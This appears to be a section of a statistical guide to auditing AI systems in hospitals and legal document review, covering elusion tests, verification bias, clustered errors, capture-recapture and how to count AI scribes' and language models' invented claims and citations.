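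If the organisation knows what share of each group it sampled, it can correct the overall error rate by weighting, as Lonkar recommends. Suppose 10% of a hospital's X-rays come from portable machines, and it checks 200 portable and 200 standard ones. If the error rates are 8% and 2%, the sample's error rate is 5%, but the rate for the hospital's whole workload is 2.6% (0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 2%). This doesn't work for cases picked because they looked difficult, since nobody knows what share of the workload they represent. The safest approach is to draw a random sample for the overall rates and report the enriched cases separately.

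### Errors that cluster

The calculations so far assume that each case is independent, but errors often come in groups. A scribe may make more errors with one doctor's accent, or an invoice reader may fail on every invoice from one supplier. Checking 30 notes from the same doctor therefore provides less information than checking one note from each of 30 doctors.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

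design effect = 1 + (cases per cluster − 1) × intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation measures how alike the cases within a cluster are, where 0 means no more alike than any other cases and 1 means identical. Suppose the clinics check 300 notes, 30 from each of ten doctors, and the correlation is 0.1. The design effect is 3.9, so the 300 notes give about as much information as 77 independent ones (300 ÷ 3.9). If none has an error, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 4%, compared with 1% for 300 independent notes. Taking two notes from each of 150 doctors would reduce the design effect to 1.1, and the 300 notes would then be equivalent to about 273 independent ones.

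The clinics can't estimate the correlation from a sample without errors, so they would have to take it from earlier data or try several plausible values. When there are errors, Lonkar recommends calculating the interval by repeatedly resampling whole clusters, such as suppliers or customers, rather than single pages. This requires a reasonable number of clusters. Whatever formula is used, a sample from only two hospitals can't reveal much about a third, as shown by the kidney model's failure on a different image format.

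### Subgroups too small to judge

A system can pass overall while failing for one group of patients or one type of document. Zhou and colleagues examined an AI system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories.

Each category had 81 notes, enough to distinguish a serious weakness from chance. If the true rate had been 88% in every category, the lowest observed rate would typically have been around 80% by chance alone. Many audits have much smaller groups. Sanayei and colleagues had 20 X-rays with unusual findings, and the system detected half of them, which gives an interval of 27% to 73%. This interval excludes the developer's figure of 95.9%, but it is too wide to show whether the system detects more than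 half of such cases.

If the system makes no errors among 20 patients from one group, its error rate for that group could still be 14%, so the result doesn't show that the system is safe for them. The organisation should list the groups that matter before the check and sample enough cases from each to reach a decision. If it can't sample enough cases from a group, it should report that group as untested. If it looks through dozens of groups afterwards, the system will appear to perform badly on some by chance, so the organisation should check any suspected weakness on new cases.

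Zhou and colleagues propose a sequential test for finding weak groups with fewer reviews. After each result, the auditor updates a score like Wald's and chooses the next case from whichever group looks most likely to fall below a set standard. In simulations, an auditor who already knew which group was weak could confirm it with as few as 15 to 25 cases. Because the auditor deliberately samples from groups that look weak, these cases can't be used to estimate the system's average error rate. Finding no weak group is reassuring only if the search was good enough to have found one.

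## Estimating what the system missed

Suppose a system processes 10,000 cases and flags 400, and experts check every flag and confirm 300. As in the simple pneumothorax audit, this gives the positive predictive value (75%) but not the sensitivity, since experts have not read the other 9,600 cases. The system has found all 300 known positives because experts checked only the cases it flagged.

### Partial verification bias

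That perfect score is an extreme case of partial verification bias, which arises when experts are more likely to judge a case if the system flagged it. The bias is obvious when experts read only the flagged cases, but easier to overlook when they also read some unflagged ones, because the results then fill a complete table. Suppose the experts read 600 randomly chosen unflagged cases and find three positives.

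| | Positive | Negative | Cases read | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 597 | 600 | 9,600 |

The experts read every flagged case but only one in 16 of the unflagged ones, so the table of the 1,000 cases they read contains too few misses and too few true negatives. As a result, the sensitivity calculated from the table, 99% (300 ÷ 303), is too high, and the specificity, 86% (597 ÷ 697), is too low.

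To correct this, the organisation counts each unflagged case in the sample 16 times. The three misses become 48 and the 597 true negatives become 9,552. Sensitivity falls to 86% (300 ÷ 348) and specificity rises to 99% (9,552 ÷ 9,652). Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the general form of this correction in 1983. In the terms used here, where the elusion rate is the share of unflagged cases that turn out to be positive:

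sensitivity = (share flagged × positive predictive value) ÷ [(share flagged × positive predictive value) + (share not flagged × elusion rate)]

In the example this is (0.04 × 0.75) ÷ [(0.04 × 0.75) + (0.96 × 0.005)], which again gives 86%.

The correction assumes that the unflagged cases the experts read are like the ones they didn't read. Random selection ensures this on average, but ordinary follow-up does not. Suppose the hospital instead relies on 600 unflagged patients whom doctors investigated because they came back with symptoms, and 12 of them are positive. Counting each of those 12 patients 16 times gives 192 misses and a sensitivity of 61%, which is probably far too low, since patients who return with symptoms are more likely to have the condition than other unflagged patients.

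If the records show that 800 of the unflagged patients had symptoms, the hospital can apply the correction to that group alone. The 12 positives then give an estimate of 16 in that group (12 × 800 ÷ 600), and the hospital needs a separate random sample of the 8,800 patients without symptoms.

### How uncertain the estimate is

The estimate of 48 misses is very uncertain because it is based on only three positive cases. The exact 95% confidence interval for 3 in 600 runs from 0.10% to 1.45%, or about 10 to 140 misses among the 9,600 unflagged cases. The sensitivity could therefore be from 68% to 97%. Even if the sample had contained no positives, there could still be 48 misses, because the elusion rate could be as high as 0.5% by the rule of three.

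It is better to start from the pass mark and work back to the sample size:

highest acceptable elusion rate = confirmed positives × (1 ÷ required sensitivity − 1) ÷ unflagged cases

If the system must find at least 80% of positives, it can miss no more than 75, which is 0.78% of the unflagged cases. To show this with 95% confidence, experts need to read about 380 unflagged cases without finding a positive, or about 990 without finding more than three. If the system must find at least 90%, they need to read about 860 without finding a positive.

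Like the acceptance plans in the previous section, these plans reject many good systems. A system with a true sensitivity of 86%, well above the 80% mark, would pass the 990-case plan only about a quarter of the time.

### The elusion test in lawsuits

Lawyers have more practice than most at looking for what a system missed. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents the other side legitimately requests, and a large company may have millions to search. Software ranks the documents by how likely they are to be relevant, and lawyers leave the lowest-ranked ones unread. An elusion test estimates how many of these unread documents are relevant.

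Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the manual for a document review product, describes how to estimate the number of relevant documents the software missed. The user fixes the score below which the software discards documents, then sets a confidence level and a sample size. The software draws a random sample of the discarded documents and stops updating its model while people review the sample. The elusion rate is the share of sampled documents that are relevant. Multiplying this rate by the total number of discarded documents gives the estimate.

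When calculating the elusion rate, Relativity counts a document as relevant if reviewers skip it or can't decide about it. Hospitals would benefit from the same cautious rule, because an unreadable scan in the sample could otherwise count as a correct negative.

A low elusion rate means little until the organisation compares the misses with what the system found. In *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example with 100,000 unread documents. Reviewers read 383 of them and find five relevant ones, which suggests that the full set contains between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents.

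| Relevant documents already found | Relevant documents probably missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 400 to 3,000 | 91% to 99% |
| 4,000 | 400 to 3,000 | 57% to 91% |

The same test result is reassuring in the first row but nearly useless in the second. The sample size of 383 comes from setting the software to 95% confidence and a margin of error of five percentage points, which is far too wide for a rate close to 1%. According to the article, finding no more than seven relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 would show that sensitivity is at least 75% in the second row.

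A judge in a 2013 case about Biomet hip implants seems to have made this mistake, according to a guide for lawyers published by The Future Society/IEEE. Biomet had used search terms to decide which documents to review, and told the court that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the excluded documents were relevant. The judge concluded that further review would turn up only "a comparatively modest number". But about 15.6 million documents had been excluded, so those percentages meant 85,800 to 207,480 relevant ones. The whole collection contained an estimated 267,150 to 481,650 relevant documents. Based on the midpoints of the two ranges, the search terms had missed nearly two in five of them.

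Experts should sample from all eligible cases that weren't flagged, whatever the reason. If a tenth of a laboratory's slides never reach the model and the check covers only those that do, a measured sensitivity of 90% corresponds to a sensitivity of about 81% across all slides (0.9 × 0.9).

### A protocol that samples both piles

The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) sets out a fuller test, which the two sides in a lawsuit can agree on before the review begins:

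1. Draw 400 documents at random from those the review marked as relevant, and 3,400 from the rest.
2. Mix the two samples and remove any sign of which pile each document came from.
3. Have lawyers who know the case read all 3,800 and mark each as relevant or not.
4. Multiply the share of relevant documents in each sample by the size of its pile, to estimate the number found and the number missed.
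5. Divide the number found by the total of both to get the sensitivity.

The first sample is needed because nobody has rechecked the documents that the review marked as relevant, and some of them are irrelevant. In the example at the start of this section, the experts had checked all 400 flags, so only the unflagged cases needed sampling.

Mixing the samples keeps people from knowing when they are reading from the discard pile. If they knew, they wouldn't expect to find anything and might read less carefully. The protocol also guards against cheating: if one side suspects that the other might draw several samples and keep the most flattering, it can ask for a list of the sampled documents before anyone reads them. An organisation checking a system it has already paid for could sensibly list its own sample before reading it.

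A sensitivity of 75% or more counts as evidence that the review was reasonably complete. The lawyers then check whether each missed document is important and whether it contains anything that the documents already found do not. A single document that meets both conditions may lead to more searching, even if the sensitivity is high. The medical equivalent would be to grade the severity of every miss in the sample.

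The 75% figure should not be used outside legal document review. The Future Society/IEEE defends it partly because it is achievable, though only seven of 53 entries reached it in a series of research trials between 2008 and 2010. It also argues that the same information tends to appear in many documents, so the missing quarter may add little. That argument does not apply to medical scans, because a tumour missed in one patient's scan will not appear in another patient's.

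The guide also recommends reading more unflagged documents when relevant ones are rarer: 2,230 if at least 10% of the collection is relevant, 5,080 if 3% to 5% is, and 12,050 if less than 1% is. Even with 12,050, the margin of error was wider than ten percentage points for half of the possible results the guide considered.

About 3.5% of cases in the running example are positive, so the recommended sample would include more than half of the unflagged cases. At five minutes per case, reviewing it would take an expert over 420 hours. The guide assumes much larger collections, so a hospital with 10,000 cases may have to accept a wider interval.

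A bigger sample of unflagged documents eventually stops helping. When between 1% and 2% of documents are relevant, even with a sample of 200,000 unflagged documents, two in five possible results would still have a margin of error wider than five percentage points. At that size, most of the uncertainty comes from the flagged sample, which has only 400 documents, few of them relevant.

### Misses outside the discard pile

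In many document reviews, people read the documents that the software ranks highest and reject those they consider irrelevant. A relevant document can therefore be missed because the software ranks it too low for anyone to read, or because a reviewer reads it and wrongly rejects it. An elusion test checks only for the first kind of miss.

Douglas Forrest, in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, illustrates the difference with an invented collection of five million documents.

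| | Reviewers accepted | Reviewers rejected | Nobody read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

With a sample from the unread pile alone, the sensitivity appears to be 76% (250,000 ÷ 330,000). With samples from all three piles, it is 37% (225,000 ÷ 605,000). Most of the drop comes from Forrest's assumption that 40% of the documents reviewers rejected were relevant, which would be an extraordinarily bad review. At 4%, the sensitivity would be 67%, which is still lower than the elusion test's 76%, but not disastrously so.

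Forrest also cites a 2024 comparison by Maura Grossman and four colleagues, using 169,000 documents from a real case. In the five results he quotes, the elusion method overstated sensitivity by 16 to 36 percentage points. In the result with the largest gap, it gave 91% when the fuller method gave 55%.

He also quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion test gave a sensitivity of 100% because the sample from the discard pile contained no relevant documents. When an expert read a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the review had classified each document, the figure was 64%. The Redgrave researchers say both numbers are right. The first concerns the software's discards, while the second also includes mistakes by the people who read the rest.

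Forrest advises plaintiffs, who benefit when courts demand more thorough tests, and he picked the examples. But judges in two large cases, over assaults on Uber passengers and the price of insulin, also refused to accept an elusion test alone and required samples from all the piles. Other courts have viewed the test more favourably. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a 2018 ruling that described it as useful for judging whether a party had handed over enough. The paper adds that federal courts have ruled on the subject too rarely to give lawyers a clear standard. Three of its five authors work for Relativity.

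Relativity's test doesn't check for human error, according to its manual. Relativity offers a second version, which samples the whole collection and also calculates sensitivity, and recommends it to users who are unsure. But this version still treats people's earlier decisions about documents as correct and doesn't send those documents to be read again.

An organisation checking an AI system therefore needs to decide whether to count only the system's misses or also the experts'. In the running example, experts rejected 100 of the 400 flags. Suppose a second panel finds that 20 of these were real. There are now 368 positives: 300 that the experts confirmed, 20 that they wrongly rejected and 48 that the system never flagged. The system's sensitivity is 87% (320 ÷ 368), slightly higher than before. The sensitivity of the system and the experts together, which is what matters to patients, is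 82% (300 ÷ 368).

### When the experts reading the sample make mistakes

Even a small error rate among the experts can badly distort the result of an elusion test. If they wrongly call one in 200 negative cases positive, a sample of 600 will contain about three false positives. The experts found three positives in the running example, so all 48 estimated misses might be the result of expert error. Experts who overlook positives lower the estimate.

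A second expert should therefore reread the positives, mixed with a random sample of the other cases. Mistakes of this kind can far exceed the uncertainty due to sampling, according to the guide from The Future Society/IEEE, and a confidence interval doesn't include them.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Many systems give each case a score and flag those above a threshold. Missed positives often score just below it, so reviewers can find more of them for the same effort by drawing a larger share of the cases they read from that range.

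Suppose 600 of the 9,600 unflagged cases have scores just below the threshold and 9,000 have much lower ones. Experts read 200 from the first group and find 13 positives, then read 400 from the second and find none. The organisation has to scale up the count from each group separately. This gives an estimate of 39 missed positives in the first group (13 × 600 ÷ 200) and zero in the second, for a sensitivity of 88%. Treating the 600 cases read by the experts as one random sample would give 208 misses and a sensitivity of 59%.

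The method gives a much better picture of the borderline cases, but even if experts find no misses in a sample of 400, there could still be as many as about 67 among the 9,000 low-scoring cases. Experts can't ignore those cases, because systems also miss obvious positives, such as the air in the centre of the chest that four commercial products missed. The method also needs a score for every case. Some products don't show their scores to the buyer, and systems that write notes usually don't produce them.

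### Planting known positives

An organisation can add known positives to the system's input instead of searching for positives among the unflagged cases. If it adds 100 old scans with confirmed tumours and the system flags 90, the estimated sensitivity for scans like these is 90%, with an interval of 82% to 95%. Like any enriched sample, this set takes far less reading than a random sample.

Planted cases also test the whole route from the scanner to the screen. If a planted scan never reaches the system, or arrives in a format the system can't read, it is missed just as a real patient's scan would be.

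The drawback is that somebody has already found these positives, as with the older X-rays in the Greater Manchester trial, so the system is likely to do better on them than on positives in routine use. Old scans may also come from machines the hospital no longer uses, and the developer may have trained the system on those scans. The fairest cases to plant are recent local ones that came to light in some other way, such as tumours that the radiologist missed and a later biopsy revealed.

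Someone has to keep a list of the planted cases and remove them afterwards. Otherwise, a fictitious patient with a real-looking tumour could end up in the hospital's statistics or on a surgeon's schedule.

### Tracing later outcomes

Some misses are discovered without anyone looking for them, as when a patient returns with a tumour, a customer sends back a faulty part, or an attacker exploits a flaw that a software scanner missed. Outcome tracing means collecting these events systematically and matching them with the system's earlier output. Its great advantage is coverage, since a hospital can follow all 9,600 unflagged patients through its records for less than it would cost for experts to read a few hundred scans.

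If 20 of these patients receive a diagnosis within a year, and the condition was already visible on the scans the system processed, the sensitivity is at most 94% (300 ÷ 320). The true figure may be much lower, because patients move away or die of something else, and a small pneumothorax may heal before anyone notices it. An expert also has to check the original scans of the 20 patients, since the condition may not have been visible on all of them.

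This method suits a system already in use better than one awaiting approval, because outcomes can take years to appear. According to DI Europe's *AI after deployment* (2026), the consultant Hugh Harvey said at that year's European Congress of Radiology that manufacturers depend on hospitals for this kind of information and could lose their licence to sell in Europe if they don't collect it.

The same article reports that Sarah Katharina Herber of the University Medical Center Mainz compared three commercial AI tools on the scans of 152 patients whose lung nodules had a laboratory diagnosis. The tools generally detected the nodules but differed considerably in how well they classified them as malignant or benign. In some subgroups, the false-negative rate was between 70% and 100%.

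Detection was good, so those rates probably refer to cancers that a tool classified as harmless rather than nodules it failed to mark, but the article doesn't say so. It also describes the size of the subgroups only as limited. The 95% interval for a tool's miss rate runs from 35% to 93% if it misses seven cancers out of ten, and from 48% to 100% if it misses five out of five. With three tools and several subgroups, an extreme figure is also more likely to arise by chance.

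Even so, if a tool misses five cases out of five, its true miss rate is very unlikely to be as low as one in ten. A hospital considering one of these products should therefore ask which patients were in the subgroup and test the tool on more patients like them. The hospital can't use these figures to estimate how often the tool would miss a cancer in ordinary work, because every patient in the study had a nodule that someone had already thought worth testing.

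### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic can estimate how many positives two readers have both missed. If one finds *a* positives, the other finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same:

estimated total = *a* × *b* ÷ *m*

Suppose the system finds 300 real positives, a radiologist who hasn't seen its output finds 290, and 250 are on both lists. The estimated total is 348, so the system's sensitivity is 86%, the same as the share of the radiologist's positives that the system found (250 ÷ 290).

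The formula assumes that the two readers miss cases independently, which is doubtful when some cases are hard for everybody. Suppose there are really 400 positives, 300 plain and 100 faint. The system and the radiologist each find 90% of the plain ones and 30% of the faint ones.

| | Plain cases | Faint cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really present | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Found by the system | 270 | 30 | 300 |
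| Found by the radiologist | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Found by both | 243 | 9 | 252 |

The formula gives a total of 357 (300 × 300 ÷ 252) and a sensitivity of 84%, when the true sensitivity is 75%. Both readers tend to find the plain cases and miss the faint ones, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance and the estimated total is too low. The formula gives the correct totals, 300 and 100, when applied separately to the plain and faint cases. An organisation can therefore reduce the error by grouping cases by something that affects their difficulty, such as tumour size or image quality, if it can sort them reliably.

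A random sample of the cases that neither reader flagged can show whether the readers are independent, which their two lists alone can't. In this example, the two found 348 positives between them. If they were independent, about nine more would remain among the roughly 9,550 cases that neither flagged, but there are actually 52. A sample of 600 of those cases should therefore contain about three positives. If only nine remained, the chance of finding that many would be just 2%.

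A third reader can also help show whether some cases are harder for everyone, which would make the simple formula underestimate the misses. They are if the system finds a much larger share of the radiologist's positives when the third reader also found them than when the third reader missed them.

Capture-recapture is most useful as a warning that takes little work to produce. If it suggests that the system misses too much, the true miss rate is probably even higher. A good result needs to be confirmed with a sample of the cases that both readers passed over, and that sample gives a more trustworthy estimate anyway.

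### Matching reports with AI output in 111,674 scans

*Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a health system that used an AI tool to look for bleeding in the skull, broken neck bones and blood clots in the lungs on 111,674 urgent CT scans between March 2020 and September 2022. As in the more thorough pneumothorax audit, software compared the radiologists' reports with the AI's output. It alerted a quality team when the AI had flagged a scan, the radiologist's report was negative and nobody had opened the AI's result.

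This happened 46 times. A second review confirmed that the radiologist had missed something in 26 of them, and in 85% of cases staff documented the correction and told the clinicians within 24 hours of the original report. This process is a worthwhile safety net, but it does not show what the AI missed, as a table of the four possible combinations makes clear.

| | Report positive | Report negative |
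|---|---|---|
| AI positive | Agreement, no review | Review only if nobody had opened the AI's result (46 scans) |
| AI negative | Possible AI misses, no review | Possible shared misses, no review |

The AI flagged 12,412 scans. All of its misses must be among the other 99,262, in the bottom row, and the workflow never sent any of those for a second look. The workflow's count of radiologists' misses is also incomplete, because it left out scans where a radiologist had opened the AI's result and wrongly dismissed it. The 26 cases are 0.02% of all the scans, but this isn't a miss rate for either the AI or the radiologists, since most of the scans presumably had nothing to find.

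To look for cases the AI missed, the health system would also have to review scans with a positive report but no AI flag, as the pneumothorax audit does. Reviewing a random sample of scans with a negative report and no AI flag would cover the remaining combination of report and AI result.

### Rescreening cervical smears

American laboratories routinely checked negative results long before AI arrived. Federal regulations require them to rescreen at least 10% of the cervical smears that their screening staff read as negative. These must include randomly chosen smears and smears from women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer, and the laboratory can't report the results of the selected smears until the second reading is complete.

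The 10% rule can't correct many missed cases. Suppose 50 of 10,000 negative smears are really abnormal. A random tenth will contain about five of these, and a second reader who spots 80% of abnormalities will correct four. The other 46 women still receive a wrong result. A quick second look at all 10,000 smears would find 20 of the errors, even if it caught only 40% of them. Choosing high-risk women for the 10% finds more errors, but only to the extent that the laboratory can identify those women.

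The rule is more useful for estimating how often the laboratory misses something. To do this, the laboratory has to keep the random smears separate from the high-risk ones, because a combined rate will usually be too high. Finding four abnormal smears in a random 1,000 would suggest 40 in the whole 10,000, with an interval of about 11 to 102. The estimate will be too low if the second reader overlooks some abnormalities, which is more likely when the reader knows a colleague has already called every smear negative.

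The same regulations require a form of outcome tracing. When a woman's new smear shows a serious abnormality or cancer, the laboratory must find any negative smears it holds from her previous five years and reread them. This focuses the rereading on the smears most likely to have been misread. But a reader who knows that the woman now has cancer may see warning signs that no one could fairly have been expected to notice. To count the genuine misses, the laboratory can mix her old smears with those of women who stayed healthy and ask someone to read them all without knowing whose is whose.

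## Finding what the system invented

Invented findings take less reading to find than missed cases, but they are harder to judge. A sentence can be right about a drug but wrong about the date, and a statement that nobody can trace to a source may still be true.

### Tracing each claim to its source

To audit generated text, the organisation draws a random sample of documents and treats each one in the same way:

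1. Collect everything the system had to work from, such as the recording of a consultation and any records it could read.
2. Split the document into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.
3. Find the passage in the source that bears on each claim, and write down where it is.
4. Class the claim as supported, contradicted (the source has something different) or unsupported (the source has nothing on the subject).
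5. Grade the severity of each contradicted or unsupported claim.
6. Report the share of claims that failed and the share of documents with at least one failed claim.

Suppose a draft note reads, "Patient stopped metformin last week because of nausea. No known drug allergies." On the recording, the patient says she stopped taking metformin, a diabetes drug, a month ago because it made her feel sick. Nobody mentions allergies.

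| Claim | Class | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| She stopped metformin | Supported | |
| She stopped last week | Contradicted | Her doctor misinterprets a blood sugar result |
| Nausea was the reason | Supported | |
| She has no known drug allergies | Unsupported | She gets a drug she is allergic to |

Two of the four claims fail. An auditor who counted sentences would report two failures out of two, and one who treated the drug and the date as a single claim would report two out of three. The organisation therefore needs a written rule for splitting sentences into claims, and it can't compare its failure rate per claim with that of an auditor who splits them differently.

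Writing down the passage takes time, but it stops reviewers from accepting a claim because it sounds right. "No known drug allergies" appears in so many notes that a reviewer reading quickly will probably accept it without checking. Computer scientists use a similar method called FActScore, which checks the individual facts in a text against a body of knowledge. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) points out that FActScore treats Wikipedia as the truth, which would not help a reviewer check a patient's allergies.

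A flag on a scan can contain several claims. "New 8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe" contains four: there is a nodule, it measures 8 mm, it is in that lobe, and it wasn't there before. The expert needs the earlier scan to check the last claim. If there are too many flags to check, the organisation should draw a random sample that includes flags staff have already accepted as well as those they dismissed.

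### Rates per claim and per document

If 1% of claims are wrong and each document holds 20 claims, the chance that a document has no errors is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, provided that errors are independent. About 18% of documents will then contain at least one error. In general:

share of documents with an error = 1 − (1 − error rate per claim)^(claims per document)

| Error rate per claim | 20 claims per document | 50 claims | 100 claims |
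|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 99% |

The formula can also convert a limit on documents with errors into a limit on wrong claims. If the system passes only when at most 5% of documents contain an error, and each document has 20 claims, at most about 0.26% of claims can be wrong.

The organisation needs both the error rate per claim and the share of notes containing an error, because a wordy system can lower the first without making fewer errors. If a scribe adds 20 correct but useless claims to notes that had 20 claims each, its error rate per claim halves, but just as many notes contain an error.

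Errors are rarely independent, though. In 100 documents with 20 claims each, a 1% error rate means 20 wrong claims. These could all be in one document or spread over 20, so the share of documents with an error could be anything from 1% to 20%, and the formula's 18% is near the top of that range. The drafts that Biro and colleagues tested averaged 2.9 errors each. If those errors had fallen at random, about 6% of the drafts would have been error-free, but 30% were. Counting the documents with errors is therefore better than calculating their number from the rate per claim.

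### Misreadings, fabrications and reasonable inferences

The classes in step 4 show whether a claim failed. To get the system fixed, the organisation also needs to know what kind of mistake the system made.

A system that examines images or computer code can misidentify something that is there, such as taking a blood vessel for a nodule, and only an expert who looks at it can tell what it is. A system that writes text can misread its source or fabricate content. In the pilot reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026), one note attributed a spouse's anxiety drug to the patient, and another turned an electrocardiogram into an echocardiogram. One draft also included fabricated advice about substance abuse that the doctor had never given. Better microphones may reduce misreadings, but they are unlikely to stop a model from adding things that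 notes of that kind usually contain.

Reasonable inferences are harder to classify. Suppose a patient mentions that she takes metformin, and the draft lists type 2 diabetes among her conditions. She never said she had it, but most clinicians would assume so. Clinicians' own notes often contain such inferences, and an auditor who counts them all as errors will flag many that doctors wouldn't want to correct. In the vendor experiment described earlier, accepting them cut the share of flagged notes by about three quarters.

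The argument for failing statements the software inferred is that some will be wrong, and the next person to read the note can't tell them apart from what the patient said. For example, doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, so a patient who takes it may not have diabetes. One draft in Taylor's pilot wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and the doctor rated the potential harm at four out of five.

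The organisation can count inferences as a separate class and report the error rate with and without them, which avoids settling the argument. It can also agree on a short list of inferences that are always acceptable, such as recording a patient's age from a date of birth. Inferences from silence, such as writing "no known drug allergies" when the source doesn't mention allergies, shouldn't be on the list. That statement may be true of most patients, but it can harm those who do have an allergy.

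### A pilot in which doctors judged their own notes

In Taylor's pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them (4.7%) with a short survey. They looked for omissions, hallucinations, "accidental inclusions" (things people did say that the note got wrong or attributed to the wrong person) and bias. They then rated, from 0 to 5, how much harm each error could cause if nobody corrected it.

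| | Notes with this error | Rated 3 to 5 | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 19 | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 23 | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 14 | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 3 | 2 |

The headline result is that 94.7% of the notes had no significant errors, meaning none rated 4 or 5. The other 19 notes had at least one. About a third of the notes had some reported error. The errors rated 3 included a false statement that a patient was on methadone and an instruction to increase a dose that contradicted the treatment plan. If errors rated 3 also count as significant, up to 55 notes (15%) had one. Omissions were more common than hallucinations, but hallucinations were more serious, with 56% rated 3 or higher compared with 30% of omissions.

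The advantage of self-review is that the doctors had been in the room, so they knew things a recording wouldn't capture, such as what they saw when they examined the patient. But they compared the draft with their memory, not with a transcript. Half of the assessments began more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter began more than 21 hours after. A doctor who has seen several other patients since may not remember whether a particular patient mentioned an allergy, and a plausible invention, such as a normal examination, is easy to accept.

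Nobody else read the notes, so the number of errors the doctors overlooked is unknown. If they noticed 60% of the serious ones, the true share of notes with a serious error would be about 9%, not 5.3%. The survey also recorded only whether each type of error was present, so a note with four hallucinations counted the same as a note with one, and the results can't provide a rate per claim.

The choice of doctors and notes may have affected the results too. The doctors were volunteers and early adopters. The project team asked each of them for 20 assessments, or 620 in all, and received little more than half despite reminders. Busy doctors may have skipped the long, complicated notes, which are probably the ones with the most errors.

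This method is quick and cheap. A hospital that copies it could have a second clinician check every claim in perhaps 50 of the assessed notes against the recordings. It could then use the share of the errors found by the second clinician that the first had also reported to estimate how far to adjust the overall figures.

The vendor separately supplied editing data for 960 notes. Doctors had left 143 of these (14.9%) unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. They had reported no problem in about two thirds of the notes they assessed, so many drafts may have needed no changes, and leaving a note unedited isn't in itself evidence of carelessness. But if errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the assessed ones, about 46 of the 143 went into patients' records with an error, including seven or eight with a serious one. The percentage of words changed doesn't show how accurate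 a draft was either, because a doctor can correct a tenfold dosing error by changing one word or rewrite half a note for style.

### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and language models often make these up. An auditor can check a citation outside the text, because the case either exists or it doesn't. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, divide citation errors into five types, which an auditor can check in order of effort:

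1. The case does not exist.
2. The case name and the reference (the volume and page where the decision is published) belong to different cases.
3. The page number is wrong.
4. The quoted words are not in the decision.
5. The decision does not support the point for which the lawyer cites it.

A lawyer can check for the first two by searching a legal database. Checking for the fifth requires reading the decision, so it is the check a hurried lawyer is most likely to skip.

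A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a case is invented. Liu and colleagues' test set included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a large free database, did not find. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 citations are invented and the database lacks 5% of real cases. The search will fail for all 20 invented citations and 49 of the 980 real ones, so an auditor who treats every failure as an invention will report a rate of 6.9% when the true rate is 2%. A dead web link doesn't prove that a source is invented either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that even AI systems that search for sources invent 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cite, but it cites a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. An auditor should therefore search a second database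 or a web archive before calling a source invented.

The most widely used count of court cases involving AI-invented content is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such content, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, the database contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. It had grown by about five cases a day since late March, when it listed 1,174. Most American entries involve people representing themselves, but those involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases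 in October 2026.

These numbers show that the problem is widespread, but some of their growth may come from courts looking harder. They also aren't an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI or how many inventions went unnoticed. The Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog showed why lawyers should never trust AI* (2026) describes a dispute over a Labrador in which one lawyer cited two invented cases, the opposing lawyers repeated them, and a judge signed an order that included them.

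For a similar reason, the database probably understates the share of errors that misrepresent real cases. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real ones and 20% were false quotations. Courts can spot an invented case with a quick search, but they have to read carefully to catch a misrepresented one.

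### How often AI systems invent legal authorities

To measure how often models hallucinate citations, Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener and Westlaw, a commercial database. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference. The rate was around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

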